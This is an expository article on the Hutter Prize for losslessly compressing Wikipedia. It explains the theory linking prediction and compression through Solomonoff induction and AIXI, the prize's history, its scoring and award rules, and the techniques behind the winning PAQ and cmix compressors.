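# The Hutter Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge

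## The theory behind the prize and its origins at IDSIA

The Hutter Prize is a cash prize for losslessly compressing a fixed extract of the English Wikipedia into fewer bytes than anyone has before. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, launched it in August 2006 with a nominal fund of 50,000 euros, which he raised to 500,000 in 2020, and he pays the winners himself. He intends the prize to encourage work on AI. His theory is that a program must predict text well to compress an encyclopedia well, and that good prediction is the key to acting well.

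### Why a predictor is a compressor

Lossless compression re-encodes a file in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who has helped run the contest since it began, explains in *Data Compression Explained* (2010) that programs that do this have two parts, a model and a coder. The model estimates how likely each possible next symbol is, and the coder gives short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the best code for a symbol of probability p is log2(1/p) bits long. A letter that the model gives a probability of 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit, and one given 1/16 takes 4. A letter predicted with certainty takes no bits. A letter given a probability of zero has no code, so a working model must give every symbol that could occur a probability above zero.

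These lengths are seldom whole numbers. A digit with probability 1/10 should take 3.32 bits, and no scheme that gives each digit its own string of bits can match that exactly. Arithmetic coding solves the problem by encoding the whole file as one number between 0 and 1. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first symbol and each as wide as that symbol's probability, and keeps the slice for the symbol that actually occurs. It then divides that slice for the second symbol, and so on. If the two letters above follow one another, the first leaves an interval 1/2 wide and the second narrows it to 1/32. Identifying an interval that narrow takes about 5 bits, the sum of the letters' individual lengths of 1 and 4 bits. Rounding adds a bit or two to the entire file, however long the file is.

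To recover the text, the decompressor runs the same model from the same starting point. It divides the interval in the same way, finds the slice containing the stored number, writes out the symbol for that slice, and moves on to the next. The compressed file doesn't contain the predictions, so the decompressor must reproduce each one exactly.

The total for a file is therefore the sum of -log2(p) over its symbols, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) identifies this sum with the model's cross-entropy on the text, the usual measure of error for a language model. Developers train language models to minimize the same quantity, which is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes their training as a maximum-compression objective. The match is so close that researchers can estimate compressed sizes from the model's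 loss without running the coder, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) does.

A compressor can also be used to make predictions. Suppose it needs 1 extra bit to store a text if the letter after a "q" is "u", and 9 extra bits if it is "a". Treating n extra bits as a probability of 2^-n gives "u" a probability of 1/2 and "a" a probability of 1/512. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves more generally that a near-optimal compressor can be turned into a nearly accurate next-token model, and vice versa, up to an additive constant.

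Hutter's favourite illustration, in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, is a string of a thousand digits that begins 14159. Someone who sees only random digits can neither compress the string nor predict the next digit, but someone who recognises the decimals of π can replace the string with a program that computes π and use it to find digit 1,001. Storing a thousand digits without the program takes about 415 bytes, at 3.32 bits a digit, so the saving is modest at best. Storing a million digits that way takes 415,000 bytes, while the program for π hardly grows.

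In this example, once the model computes π, it needs no further information to produce the digits, so the full description is just the model. Hutter therefore adds the length of the model to the length of the data under that model, a rule that statisticians call minimum description length. Without the first term, the best "model" would be one that contains the whole file and predicts it perfectly. A model that treats all files alike has almost no length but compresses nothing. Useful models lie between these extremes. The prize applies this reasoning by counting the size of entrants' programs as well as their archives.

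### The shortest program

The search for the smallest total leads, in the limit, to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed it in 1965 as a measure of the information in an object. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since a translator from one language to another adds only a fixed number of bits.

No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every file. Finding a program that outputs a file proves that the file's complexity is at most the length of that program. But proving that no shorter program exists would require determining what every shorter program does, including those that nobody can prove will halt or run forever. Hutter notes that even if an entrant found the shortest possible program for the Wikipedia file, no one would ever know it. He also suggests, as a thought experiment,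 that if the universe runs on simple, computable laws from a simple initial state, a program of a few kilobytes could in principle simulate it, locate the file inside and print it.

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff had already, in 1964, turned the same idea into a method of prediction. Take every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, give a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^-ℓ, and let them all vote on the next symbol. In symbols, with U standing for a universal computer and x for the data,

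$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and the forecast for a next symbol b is ξ(xb)/ξ(x). Each extra bit halves a program's vote, so of two explanations that both fit, one of 100 bits outweighs one of 110 bits by 1,024 to 1. Programs that predict wrongly drop out as the data come in. Solomonoff showed that these forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever some program can compute the true probabilities, and the forecaster need not know which program that is.

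Mahoney argued that any way of spreading probability over infinitely many programs must eventually favour shorter ones, in a rationale for the prize that Bowery (2006) excerpted for a newsgroup in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*. A reader, Dmitry Kazakov, called this a fallacy, since one can choose a distribution in which every program below any given length is wrong. Kazakov had a point, because Mahoney's argument shows only that the probabilities must eventually shrink, not why a program of length ℓ should get the weight 2^-ℓ. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, more openly rest the choice on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit. The convergence theorem then justifies this weighting, because the predictions of a forecaster who uses it will converge to the correct ones in any computable world.

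### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only watches. An agent also acts, and its actions change what it will see next. Hutter's step was to put Solomonoff's mixture into decision theory, at the place where the theory calls for the true probabilities of the environment, which an agent in an unknown world does not have. The result is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an optimal agent. In each cycle k the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. AIXI picks its action by the rule

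$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that, given the agent's actions, would produce that history of observations and rewards, and it weights each program by its simplicity. This is Solomonoff's weighting of programs with actions added as an input. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the final cycle m. To its left, the alternating sums and maxima plan ahead by averaging over the environment's possible responses and selecting the best action at each later step. The leftmost maximum gives the action to take now.

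Popular accounts simplify this further. Mahoney, for example, wrote that the agent should guess that the shortest program consistent with its experience controls the environment. This is a fair approximation because short programs dominate the sum, but AIXI includes every consistent program.

What Hutter proved is narrower than what some of his admirers later announced. In the first paper, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, showed that his extended mixture converges to the true environment, offered "strong arguments" that the agent is the most intelligent unbiased one possible, and admitted to "certain difficulties in proving rigorously" in what sense it is optimal. For plain sequence prediction he had only a weak error bound in a very limited setting. The cleanest statement of optimality came in the work with Shane Legg, who defined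 an agent's universal intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}V_\mu^\pi$$

Here V is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment, and the sum covers all computable environments. AIXI has the highest score of any agent. This is largely by construction, because AIXI and the score weight environments by the same rule, so someone who rejects that rule need not accept the ranking.

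The theory assumes unlimited computation. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is. Hutter therefore built a bounded version, AIXItl, which does at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per cycle. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) gives its running time as of the order t·2^l. For 100-byte programs, the factor 2^l exceeds 10^240. David Kinny, a critic in the newsgroup debates of 2006, called such results irrelevant to AI with realistic resources and noted that Hutter's 2000 paper never mentions compression. Mahoney conceded a good deal in his reply, writing that the prize existed to support "the lesser goal of language modeling" and that AIXI came in because it helped to justify the approach.

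In his first paper, Hutter distinguishes passive problems, such as predicting a sequence, from active ones, such as playing a game, and says that active problems do not reduce to prediction. Compressing a text file is a passive problem, so the prize tests only the predictive part of AIXI, which comes from Solomonoff, and not the planning.

### What belongs to IDSIA

IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a Swiss research institute run jointly by two universities in the canton of Ticino. Its offices were then at Manno, near Lugano. Hutter's first paper on AIXI, posted on 3 April 2000, lists a private address in Munich, although accounts of the prize often treat AIXI as a product of IDSIA. The first version under the institute's name was Technical Report IDSIA-14-00, from December of that year. In both, Hutter calls the agent AIξ, after the Greek letter for Solomonoff's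 mixture. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a fuller exposition that he wrote at IDSIA, uses the spelling AIXI.

By the end of 2004, Hutter was a senior researcher at IDSIA. In his job notice *PhD/Postdoc Position Available*, he promised recruits that they would work with him and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher and one of the institute's directors. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the project, according to a notice Hutter reproduces in *Marcus Hutter in the Press*. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. A reviewer in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* judged the claim of universal optimality justified under his assumptions.

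Hutter left IDSIA for the Australian National University in Canberra in 2006, according to a biography at the Lifeboat Foundation, but it is unclear whether he had moved by the time the prize was announced on 6 August. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006), dated January and posted in May, still gives his address in Manno, Switzerland, and the prize announcement still places him at IDSIA. The contest soon had a postal address in Australia, but the Hutter Prize's *Pledge Agreement*, a form for would-be donors that lists his Canberra address, is undated.

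AIXI grew from a preprint into a book at IDSIA. The contest's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, describes the contest as privately run and funded, so the money did not come from IDSIA. The idea of testing AI by compressing text did not come from there either, at least not directly.

### Text compression as a test

In 1996 Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil published a text compressor in which a neural network predicted the next character and an arithmetic coder used the predictions to encode the text. Mahoney (2000), then at the Florida Institute of Technology, built his own neural compressor and wrote that he was following their approach. His work is a second, weaker link between IDSIA and the contest, and he had by then already proposed the test that the contest uses.

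In the one-page proposal *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) argued that ideal compression is harder than passing the Turing test, in which a machine must give answers that a human judge cannot tell from a person's. A machine can fool the judge with a distorted copy of human speech, for instance by always giving the most likely answer, but the shortest encoding requires the exact probabilities of human language. Both tasks take the same knowledge, because someone who can answer "What are roses?" can also predict likely endings for "Roses are ___". Compression also gives a numerical score rather than a pass or a fail.

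He tried seven compressors on two English novels, reduced to 26 letters and the space. The best needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 on *Far from the Madding Crowd*. Experiments in which people guessed the next letter had put the information content of English at no more than 1.3 bits per character. He then scrambled the texts by swapping phrases, words, or letters within words, which damages the English without changing the size of the file. The better compressors had made more use of syntax and meaning. Seven programs and two books are limited evidence, but the test addresses the right question, which is whether gains in compression come from structure that a reader would recognise.

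In 2004 Mahoney asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a $50,000 prize of this kind, but it declined. The next summer Jim Bowery, a technology-prize enthusiast who had once put up $1,000 of his own money for an amateur rocket launch, came up with nearly the same plan. In *The C-Prize*, a newsgroup post, Bowery (2005) proposed paying whoever wrote the smallest program that outputs a large body of text with no input. Mahoney's 1999 paper was one of his inspirations, and he took the idea of a fund that pays out in proportion to progress from the Methuselah Mouse Prize, a contest to keep mice alive longer. His payout formula is algebraically equivalent to the one the Hutter Prize adopted.

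Mahoney answered within two days, and much of the contest took shape in that exchange. Bowery wanted a terabyte of text. Mahoney thought a gigabyte was about right, since a person who hears 150 words a minute, twelve hours a day for twenty years, takes in about 4 gigabytes, or 1 gigabyte when zipped. Bowery suggested Wikipedia, which Mahoney called a "nice choice". Half an hour later, Mahoney brought up AIXI as a more general argument for linking compression with intelligence. Bowery had come across the AIXI paper before but had read only the abstract. He now saw that he could show it to a philanthropist, who could have a mathematician check the proof. The theory therefore came in after the contest had been outlined, and it served first as an argument for funding. Clarity.fm's *Artificial Intelligence*, a profile of Bowery on a site for hiring advisers, credits him with conceiving the prize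 in 2005. The newsgroup posts support this for the prize as it came to exist, although Mahoney's failed application came first.

### August 2006

The philanthropist turned out to be Hutter. By then Mahoney had built a public ranking of compressors, the Large Text Compression Benchmark, without funding. Its test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of 3 March 2006, and a smaller file, enwik8, is the first 100 million bytes (Mahoney, 2011, *About the Test Data*). His stated aim was to encourage research in natural language processing (Mahoney, 2006, *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*).

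Mahoney and Hutter disagreed about which file the prize should use. Mahoney wanted the full gigabyte, enwik9, which is close to the amount of language an adult has processed since birth. Hutter preferred the smaller enwik8, which people could download through a modem and process on an ordinary home computer. He also expected clever compressors to be slow, and feared that a large file would exclude the best ideas. Hutter, who was funding the prize, prevailed, and the contest moved to enwik9 only in 2020. Hutter chaired the committee and managed the fund, Mahoney ran the competition, and Bowery verified claims and looked for sponsors.

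Bowery announced the prize on 6 August 2006. In *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, Bowery (2006) wrote that AI researchers finally had an objective measure of their machines' intelligence, and that Hutter had proved that the most succinct model of the world also predicts it best. The next day Ted Dunning replied that statisticians had known for decades that the best probabilities give the smallest files. Mahoney agreed that this idea was old, credited it to Shannon, and explained that Hutter's result concerned the behaviour of a goal-seeking agent in an unknown environment. Entrants had to beat 18,324,887 bytes, the mark set in March by Mahoney's own program, paq8f.

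## How an entry is scored, checked and paid

The contest's current file, enwik9, is ten times as long as the original, but the task is the same. An entrant writes a compressor that turns the file into a self-extracting archive, a program that recreates the file exactly when run. The archive must work without a network connection, an outside dictionary or any other input. Under the current rules, an entry's total size S is the combined length of the compressor and the archive in bytes.

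As of June 2026, the programmers Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll (2024) hold the record with *fx2-cmix*. Its compressor is 441,463 bytes and its archive is 110,351,665 bytes, so S is 110,793,128 bytes. Compressed text makes up all but 0.6% of that. The rest includes about 140,000 bytes of program and a 100,088-byte dictionary, which count twice because they are in both files. It also includes a 201,043-byte list for rearranging the articles, which is only in the compressor.

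Compression and decompression must each finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on Geekbench 5, a standard test of processor speed. A slower machine therefore gets more time. The two official test machines score about 1,427 and 1,310 on one core, which gives limits of 49 and 53 hours. Orav and Knoll rented a cloud machine with a score of 1,026, so they had 68 hours, and used about 65. Each program may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space for temporary files, but no GPU. The Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* gives a time limit of 100 hours and a record of about 116 MB, but both figures are out of date.

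An entrant may instead submit the decompressor separately from the archive, but then the decompressor's length counts twice. In the standard format, it already adds to the length of both files, because a compressor that writes a self-extracting archive has to contain the decompressor. Without the doubling, an entrant could put the whole compressed text inside the decompressor and submit a compressor that does nothing, without showing how to compress the file. The doubling raises the counted size of such an entry from about 110 MB to about 220 MB.

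### Publication and testing

Entrants must publish their programs, well-documented source code under an open-source licence, and an explanation of their ideas. The public then has at least 30 days to comment before Hutter makes an award. The files for a later entry, *cmix-obias*, include build instructions, an ideas document and checksums. They also include a three-second test of whether a processor approximates certain divisions and square roots the same way as the machine that built the entry. A single difference in rounding could change a prediction and corrupt the rest of the file.

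The judges' test is simple but slow. In *Re: HKCP Time*, Mahoney (2021) describes running cmix-hp, an earlier program of Knoll's, on a Lenovo laptop. It took a little over 52 hours to compress enwik9 and about as long to restore it. He then compared the result with the original byte by byte. A smaller test that should have taken 5 hours took 12.5 with the laptop's lid closed.

Bowery tried to test the same program on another machine. Decompression ran for 37 hours, reached 90% and crashed. In *Guidance for new contestants*, Bowery (2024) says every winning program since 2021 has crashed on that computer, and he blames a compiler bug. He advises entrants to measure their speed on a rented Google cloud machine, so that anyone can repeat the run on the same configuration. A program's length also varies slightly with the processor it is built for, which can affect the payout.

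Mullen (2024), in *Are executable packers against the spirit of the contest?*, asked about a tool that had cut a recent decompressor from about 400 KB to 150 KB by compressing the program itself. Mahoney replied the same day that such tools are allowed. But they can't win a prize on their own, because the next winner must save more than 1.1 million bytes, and all the code and tables in Orav and Knoll's entry, counted in both files, come to about 682,000 bytes.

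### The award

The award is proportional to the improvement. If L is the previous record,

$$\text{award}=500{,}000\text{ euros}\times\frac{L-S}{L}$$

Orav and Knoll reduced the record by 1.59%, from 112,578,322 bytes to 110,793,128, and the Hutter Prize's main page lists their award as 7,950 euros. The formula gives 7,929 euros if the percentage isn't rounded. Their total then became the new L. The minimum award is 1% of the fund, or 5,000 euros, so the next winner must reduce L by at least 1%, to a total below 109,685,197 bytes.

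The 500,000 euros is only a multiplier. Hutter does not reduce it after an award, so a 1% improvement earns 5,000 euros however many people have won before. If he did, later entrants would earn less for the same percentage, even though each further gain is likely to be harder. He also could not design a formula that pays out exactly 500,000 euros in total, because nobody can know how far enwik9 can be compressed. In theory he could owe more than that, since someone who halved the record three times would earn 750,000 euros.

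Hutter expects to pay much less than 500,000 euros. A hundred successive improvements of 1% would earn that sum, but they would reduce the 2019 result of 116.7 MB to 116.7 × 0.99^100, or about 43 MB, which is 0.34 bits per character. Shannon's lowest estimate for human readers was 0.6 bits per character, which corresponds to 75 MB and, by Hutter's calculation, a total payout of about 223,000 euros. He thinks improvements of at most 1% a year are realistic. The awards listed on the prize page since 2006, for both files, add up to 37,895 euros. The total at the top of the page, 29,945 euros, omits the award to Orav and Knoll.

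The formula pays slightly more to entrants who split an improvement into smaller steps. Three steps of 1% pay 15,000 euros, while the same reduction in a single step pays about 14,850. Hutter notes that a formula based on the logarithm of L/S would remove the difference, but he thinks the extra 150 euros isn't worth the risk of a rival beating the record between steps. An entrant who breaks their own record within 30 days also forfeits the earlier claim.

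### What the rules prevent

Judges can check exact reproduction with a yes-or-no test. If entrants could drop unimportant details, someone would have to decide which details were unimportant, and Hutter sees no clear way to do that fairly. For example, a "y" typed for a "z" may be a random error or may reflect the keyboard layout of the writer's country, and a program that modeled that pattern would compress better. An entrant with a good lossy method can still use it by adding a table of corrections. All entrants have to encode the same errors in the text, so the requirement gives no one an advantage.

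The decompressor's size counts toward the score because the decompressor could otherwise contain the whole file. In Hutter's extreme example, a 1 GB "decompressor" prints enwik9 from an empty archive, which would score a perfect zero if only the archive counted. A decompressor that includes a large vocabulary or a language model with billions of parameters would have the same advantage to a lesser degree.

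The prize also counts the compressor's size, which is less usual. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* counts only the archive and the decompressor, so it lists *fx2-cmix* at 110,351,665 bytes. Hutter argues that the compressor does the learning, that the decompressor only predicts, and that AI needs both. If he asked for a compressor but ignored its length, an entrant could submit one that contained the finished archive and a few instructions for writing it out, and never reveal the months of handwork or supercomputer time behind it. Under his rule, the copy of the archive inside the compressor would add another 110 MB to the score. Hand-built word tables also add two to three times as many bytes to the score under this rule, which encourages entrants to write short programs that derive such tables from enwik9.

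This limits the size of what entrants prepare in advance, but not the effort or outside help that goes into it. Orav and Knoll chose their article order with a large embedding model, which turns each article into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and then did some sorting by hand. Their entry includes the resulting 201,043-byte list but not the embedding model, so the model doesn't count toward the entry's size.

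Machine-learning researchers usually test a program on data it has not seen. Hutter uses no such test set, and even accepts programs that fail on every file except enwik9. He argues that a secret test set might leak, and that a public source such as Wikipedia may already be in a large model's training data. His scoring penalises memorisation directly, because text stored in a program adds to the entry's size. A program that learns as it compresses must also predict each passage before learning from it, so remembering earlier text helps only if later text resembles it.

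The hardware limits are meant to reward ideas over spending. One of the most successful early entrants wrote to the committee that the best computer he could find had 512 MB of memory and was 7 or 8 km away by bicycle. Hutter also calculated that if 5,000 people each had to spend 100 euros on extra memory, together they would spend as much as the entire fund.

He considered penalizing slow programs instead of setting a fixed time limit. The theoretical version of this penalty adds one bit to the score each time the running time doubles. A program that runs for 30 days would be penalized only about 21 bits (less than 3 bytes) more than one that finishes in a second, which is too little to deter anyone.

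Hutter describes the time limit as one for a single processor core, since a fixed number of hours on any number of cores would favour supercomputers. The rules page also gives the Lenovo's score with four cores, 4,667, which would reduce its limit to 15 hours. Hutter excludes GPUs because they favour algorithms that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which puts other kinds of algorithm at a disadvantage. The ban keeps out programs such as the one in *tufazip* (He, 2026), which reached 105,388,353 bytes on Mahoney's benchmark. That program needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs for about a week, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026).

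### The 2020 expansion and its first winner

The contest took its present form on 21 February 2020, when Bowery (2020) announced its expansion in *Hutter Prize Goes Big*. Hutter increased the file size, the prize money and the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold. Ordinary computers could now handle the larger file, and he could afford larger prizes. He had also seen language models improve greatly by training on billions of words, and now leaned towards Mahoney's argument for using the full gigabyte, because human-level compression might not be possible on less.

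The requirement to publish source code was also new. Alexander Rhatushnyak had won all four awards for enwik8 without releasing the source code of his winning programs, which made it hard for others to compete with him or build on his ideas. The rule came too late to apply to his last program, phda9, whose code remained private. A version of phda9 set the starting mark for enwik9, at 116,673,681 bytes.

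Nobody beat that mark for nearly a year, so from 1 January 2021 Hutter relaxed it by 5,000 bytes a day, or about 1.5% a year. Within eight months, a program that only equalled phda9 would have met the 1% requirement. Hutter made the change gradual so that the prize would not go to whoever noticed the new rule first.

Artemiy Margaritov entered a program called starlit on 31 May. It beat the original mark by 1.13% and so did not need the relaxation, but Hutter added the accumulated bonus to the award anyway. The prize page and Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner* both give the award as 9,000 euros, and the Slashdot piece puts the bonus at 60%. The Hutter Prize's FAQ gives 8,260 euros, which equals the 5,000-euro minimum plus 150 days at 21.73 euros a day. But an improvement of 1.13% is worth 5,660 euros before the bonus, and adding the same bonus gives about 8,920. The 9,000-euro figure is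 therefore more plausible, and the running total on the prize page includes it.

Starlit also exceeded the time limit, which was then 50,000/T hours. That allowed 60 hours on a computer belonging to a friend of Hutter's, and starlit took 67. Hutter accepted it "for this time". Knoll's cmix-hp was about 1% smaller than starlit but 10% slower, and in July Hutter proposed raising the limit permanently to 70,000/T so that he could reconsider cmix-hp. It still took 52 hours on Mahoney's laptop, where the new limit was 49. Knoll reported that after he made it 10% faster, it no longer beat starlit by the required 1%. Cmix-hp never won a prize.

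Hutter can make such exceptions. Entrants have no legal claim to payment, and he alone decides whether to recognise a record and how much, if anything, to pay for it. He can also change the rules without notice. He has said he intends to fund the contest even after his death.

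## How to build a compressor that wins

Hutter has paid for eight records since 2006. The Hutter Prize's main page listed these awards as of 27 June 2026:

| Date | Winner | Program | File | Total size (bytes) | Reduction | Award (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Sep 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | enwik8 | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | 3,416 |
| 14 May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | enwik8 | 16,481,655 | 3.5% | 1,732 |
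| 23 May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | enwik8 | 15,949,688 | 3.2% | 1,614 |
| 4 Nov 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | enwik8 | 15,284,944 | 4.17% | 2,085 |
| 31 May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | enwik9 | 115,352,938 | 1.13% | 9,000 |
| 16 Jul 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast-cmix | enwik9 | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | 5,187 |
| 2 Feb 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | enwik9 | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | 6,911 |
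| 3 Sep 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | enwik9 | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | 7,950 |

Rhatushnyak reduced the enwik8 record by 16.6% in all, and the four later winning programs reduced the enwik9 record by 5.0%. All eight programs build on PAQ, a family of free compressors that grew out of the neural compressor Mahoney wrote in 2000.

### Mixing predictions one bit at a time

A PAQ program predicts the file bit by bit. Before each bit, many small models estimate the probability that it will be a 1, and the program combines their estimates into a single probability. *fx2-cmix* prints a count of 461 models when it runs.

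Each model uses a different part of the preceding text as its context. One may use the last three characters, another the current word and the word before it, and another the table cell directly above. The context selects an entry in a large lookup table, which holds a short history of the bits that followed the same context earlier. The model then looks up how often a history like that has led to a 1. A model with a six-character context soon learns that "Englan" leads to "d". It has no history to use for a name that hasn't appeared before, so a model with a shorter context does better there.

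To combine the estimates, the program converts each probability to its log-odds,

$$x_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

which is zero for a probability of 1/2, positive above that and negative below. It multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up, and converts the sum back into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i x_i}}$$

Suppose two models forecast probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 that the next bit is a 1, and their weights are 0.7 and 0.5. The log-odds are 1.386 and 0.405, so the weighted sum is 0.7 × 1.386 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 1.173, which converts back to a probability of 0.764. The arithmetic coder then uses 0.39 bits if the next bit is a 1 and 2.08 bits if it is a 0.

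Log-odds give more influence to a model that is nearly certain. A change from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely affect an ordinary average, but it raises the log-odds by 2.3, more than a change from 0.5 to 0.9 does. When models agree, the combined forecast can also be more confident than any of them. With both weights at 1, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6 would combine to 0.857.

Once the program knows the bit, y, it corrects every weight:

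$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(y-p)\,x_i$$

Here η is a small learning rate. If the bit in the example is a 1, the error y − p is 0.236. With a learning rate of 0.02, the weights rise to 0.707 and 0.502, and the same two forecasts would now give 0.7655 instead of 0.7637. The first weight rises more because the first model predicted the 1 more strongly. The loss is −ln p for a 1 and −ln(1−p) for a 0, and in both cases its derivative with respect to w_i is −(y−p)x_i, so the correction moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

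This is a single-layer neural network that trains while it compresses. The decompressor repeats the same corrections, so the archive doesn't need to store any weights. Working versions keep many sets of weights and choose one by context, since the best mix inside a link may work poorly in the middle of a sentence. They then adjust the mixed forecast based on what happened after similar earlier forecasts.

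Mahoney's results on enwik8 give a rough idea of how much learned weights help. His paq1 of 2001, which averages its models with fixed weights, compresses the file to 22.2 MB. With learned weights and other changes, paq6 compresses it to 19.6 MB. The prize's starting baseline, paq8f, compresses it to 18.3 MB.

### Rhatushnyak's dictionary

Another PAQ developer, Przemysław Skibiński, had already added a step that replaces common words with short codes from an English dictionary. Shortening the text helps even a good predictor, because there are fewer bits to predict and a context of, say, five bytes covers more of the preceding text. In Mahoney's tests, the dictionary cut the compressed text of enwik8 by 472,000 bytes but made the program 770,000 bytes longer, which is a net loss because the prize counts both.

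Rhatushnyak used a dictionary that saved more space than it took up. In the newsgroup thread *Hutter prize entries?* (Goldshteyn, 2006), Mahoney explained that Rhatushnyak had tuned the word list to enwik8, inserted it into the middle of the finished program and compressed the two together. The decompressor for paq8hp5, his first winning entry, took only 174,616 bytes. Between 20 August and 25 September 2006 he submitted six versions, raising his improvement over the baseline from 2.6% to 6.8%.

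His later programs also rewrite Wikipedia's markup into a more predictable form and restore it afterwards. Orav and Knoll's version, for example, replaces some of the codes that web pages use for special characters with the characters themselves. Rhatushnyak published no breakdown of his gains, but Orav has tested a Wikipedia transform and a dictionary with one of his own models. Together, the transform and dictionary shortened enwik9 from 1 billion bytes to 594 million before compression, and cut the model's output by 6.6%, from 135.2 MB to 126.2 MB. That is a larger reduction than the four enwik9 awards have achieved combined, although a full mixture of models would probably gain less from the same step.

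### Closed code

Two entries reached the committee before Rhatushnyak's, both on 16 August 2006. Rudi Cilibrasi added a model that tracks open brackets and saved 0.9%, just short of the required 1%. Dmitry Shkarin saved 1.5% but used 1.65 GB of memory. The rules had not yet set a memory limit, and Mahoney had to upgrade his own computer to check the claims. The committee set the limit at 1 GB, and neither entry won.

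A week later Cilibrasi warned that the rules gave self-interested entrants a strong incentive to keep their source code secret, and he proposed a separate contest for open-source programs. Mahoney replied that authors could get around an open-source rule by making their code unreadable. He expected open programs to have the advantage anyway, because many people could work on them, and he doubted that any one person could have produced PAQ.

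For the next eleven years the awards went to Rhatushnyak's four programs, which are still closed-source according to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* FAQ. The last two awards were more than eight years apart. Even so, Mahoney records that the programmer Bill Pettis put improvements from paq8hp5 into an open PAQ version within two months, and that Knoll later drew on the code of paq8hp12any, a variant of the 2007 winner. But nobody could build on decomp8 or phda9 in the same way.

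Since 2020, when Hutter began to require source code, each new winner has started from the previous winner's program. Three awards came within fourteen months. The prize money had also gone up tenfold, so the rule may not be the only reason the awards came so quickly.

### cmix and its neural network

Knoll released the first version of cmix in 2014. It had more models and more layers of mixing than its PAQ ancestors. It also needed over 20 GB of memory, far more than the prize allowed.

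In November 2016 he added an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that updates a memory as it reads. The total for enwik9 fell from 123.2 MB to 121.9 MB, about 1.0%, and the running time rose by half. Such a network is a mediocre compressor by itself, and Knoll's lstm-compress, which relies on one, needs 174 MB for the same file. It can still improve a mixture if it is right where the other models are wrong, and a network that generalises tends to make different mistakes from models that look up exact contexts.

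By August 2019 cmix had reached 115.9 MB, slightly better than phda9's 116.6 MB. It took a week and 26 GB to get there.

### Putting similar articles together

Margaritov's starlit combines a version of cmix reduced to fit in about 10 GB with phda9's dictionary step. It also reorders the articles, which was a new idea. All these programs learn as they go, and their tables have limited room, so what they learned most recently is the most useful. If two articles about Polish rivers are 500 MB apart, much of what the program learned from the first may be gone by the time it reaches the second. Starlit therefore puts articles next to each other when one helps to predict the other.

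The decompressor does not need the list of the new order because, as Mahoney describes it, sorting the articles by title restores the original order.

Starlit beat phda9 by 1.13%, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of reordering, because starlit also used a different set of models and had less memory than the full cmix. Changes in cmix's results are better evidence. When Knoll added ideas from starlit and from his own cmix-hp to cmix in 2021, the total for enwik9 dropped by 4.2 MB, or 3.6%, while the compressed size of enwik8, which starlit does not reorder, changed by 345 bytes. Reordering probably accounts for most of that 3.6%, though cmix-hp's main change, a larger memory for one model, would also help more on a long file.

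### Speed as compression

cmix-hp enlarged PPMd, a model that predicts the next character by finding the longest run of preceding characters that also appeared earlier and counting which characters followed it. Knoll let PPMd's tables grow to 21.4 GB and kept most of them on disk to stay within the memory limit. The code still includes a warning that this writes enough data to shorten the life of a solid-state drive. The resulting entry was too slow to win in 2021.

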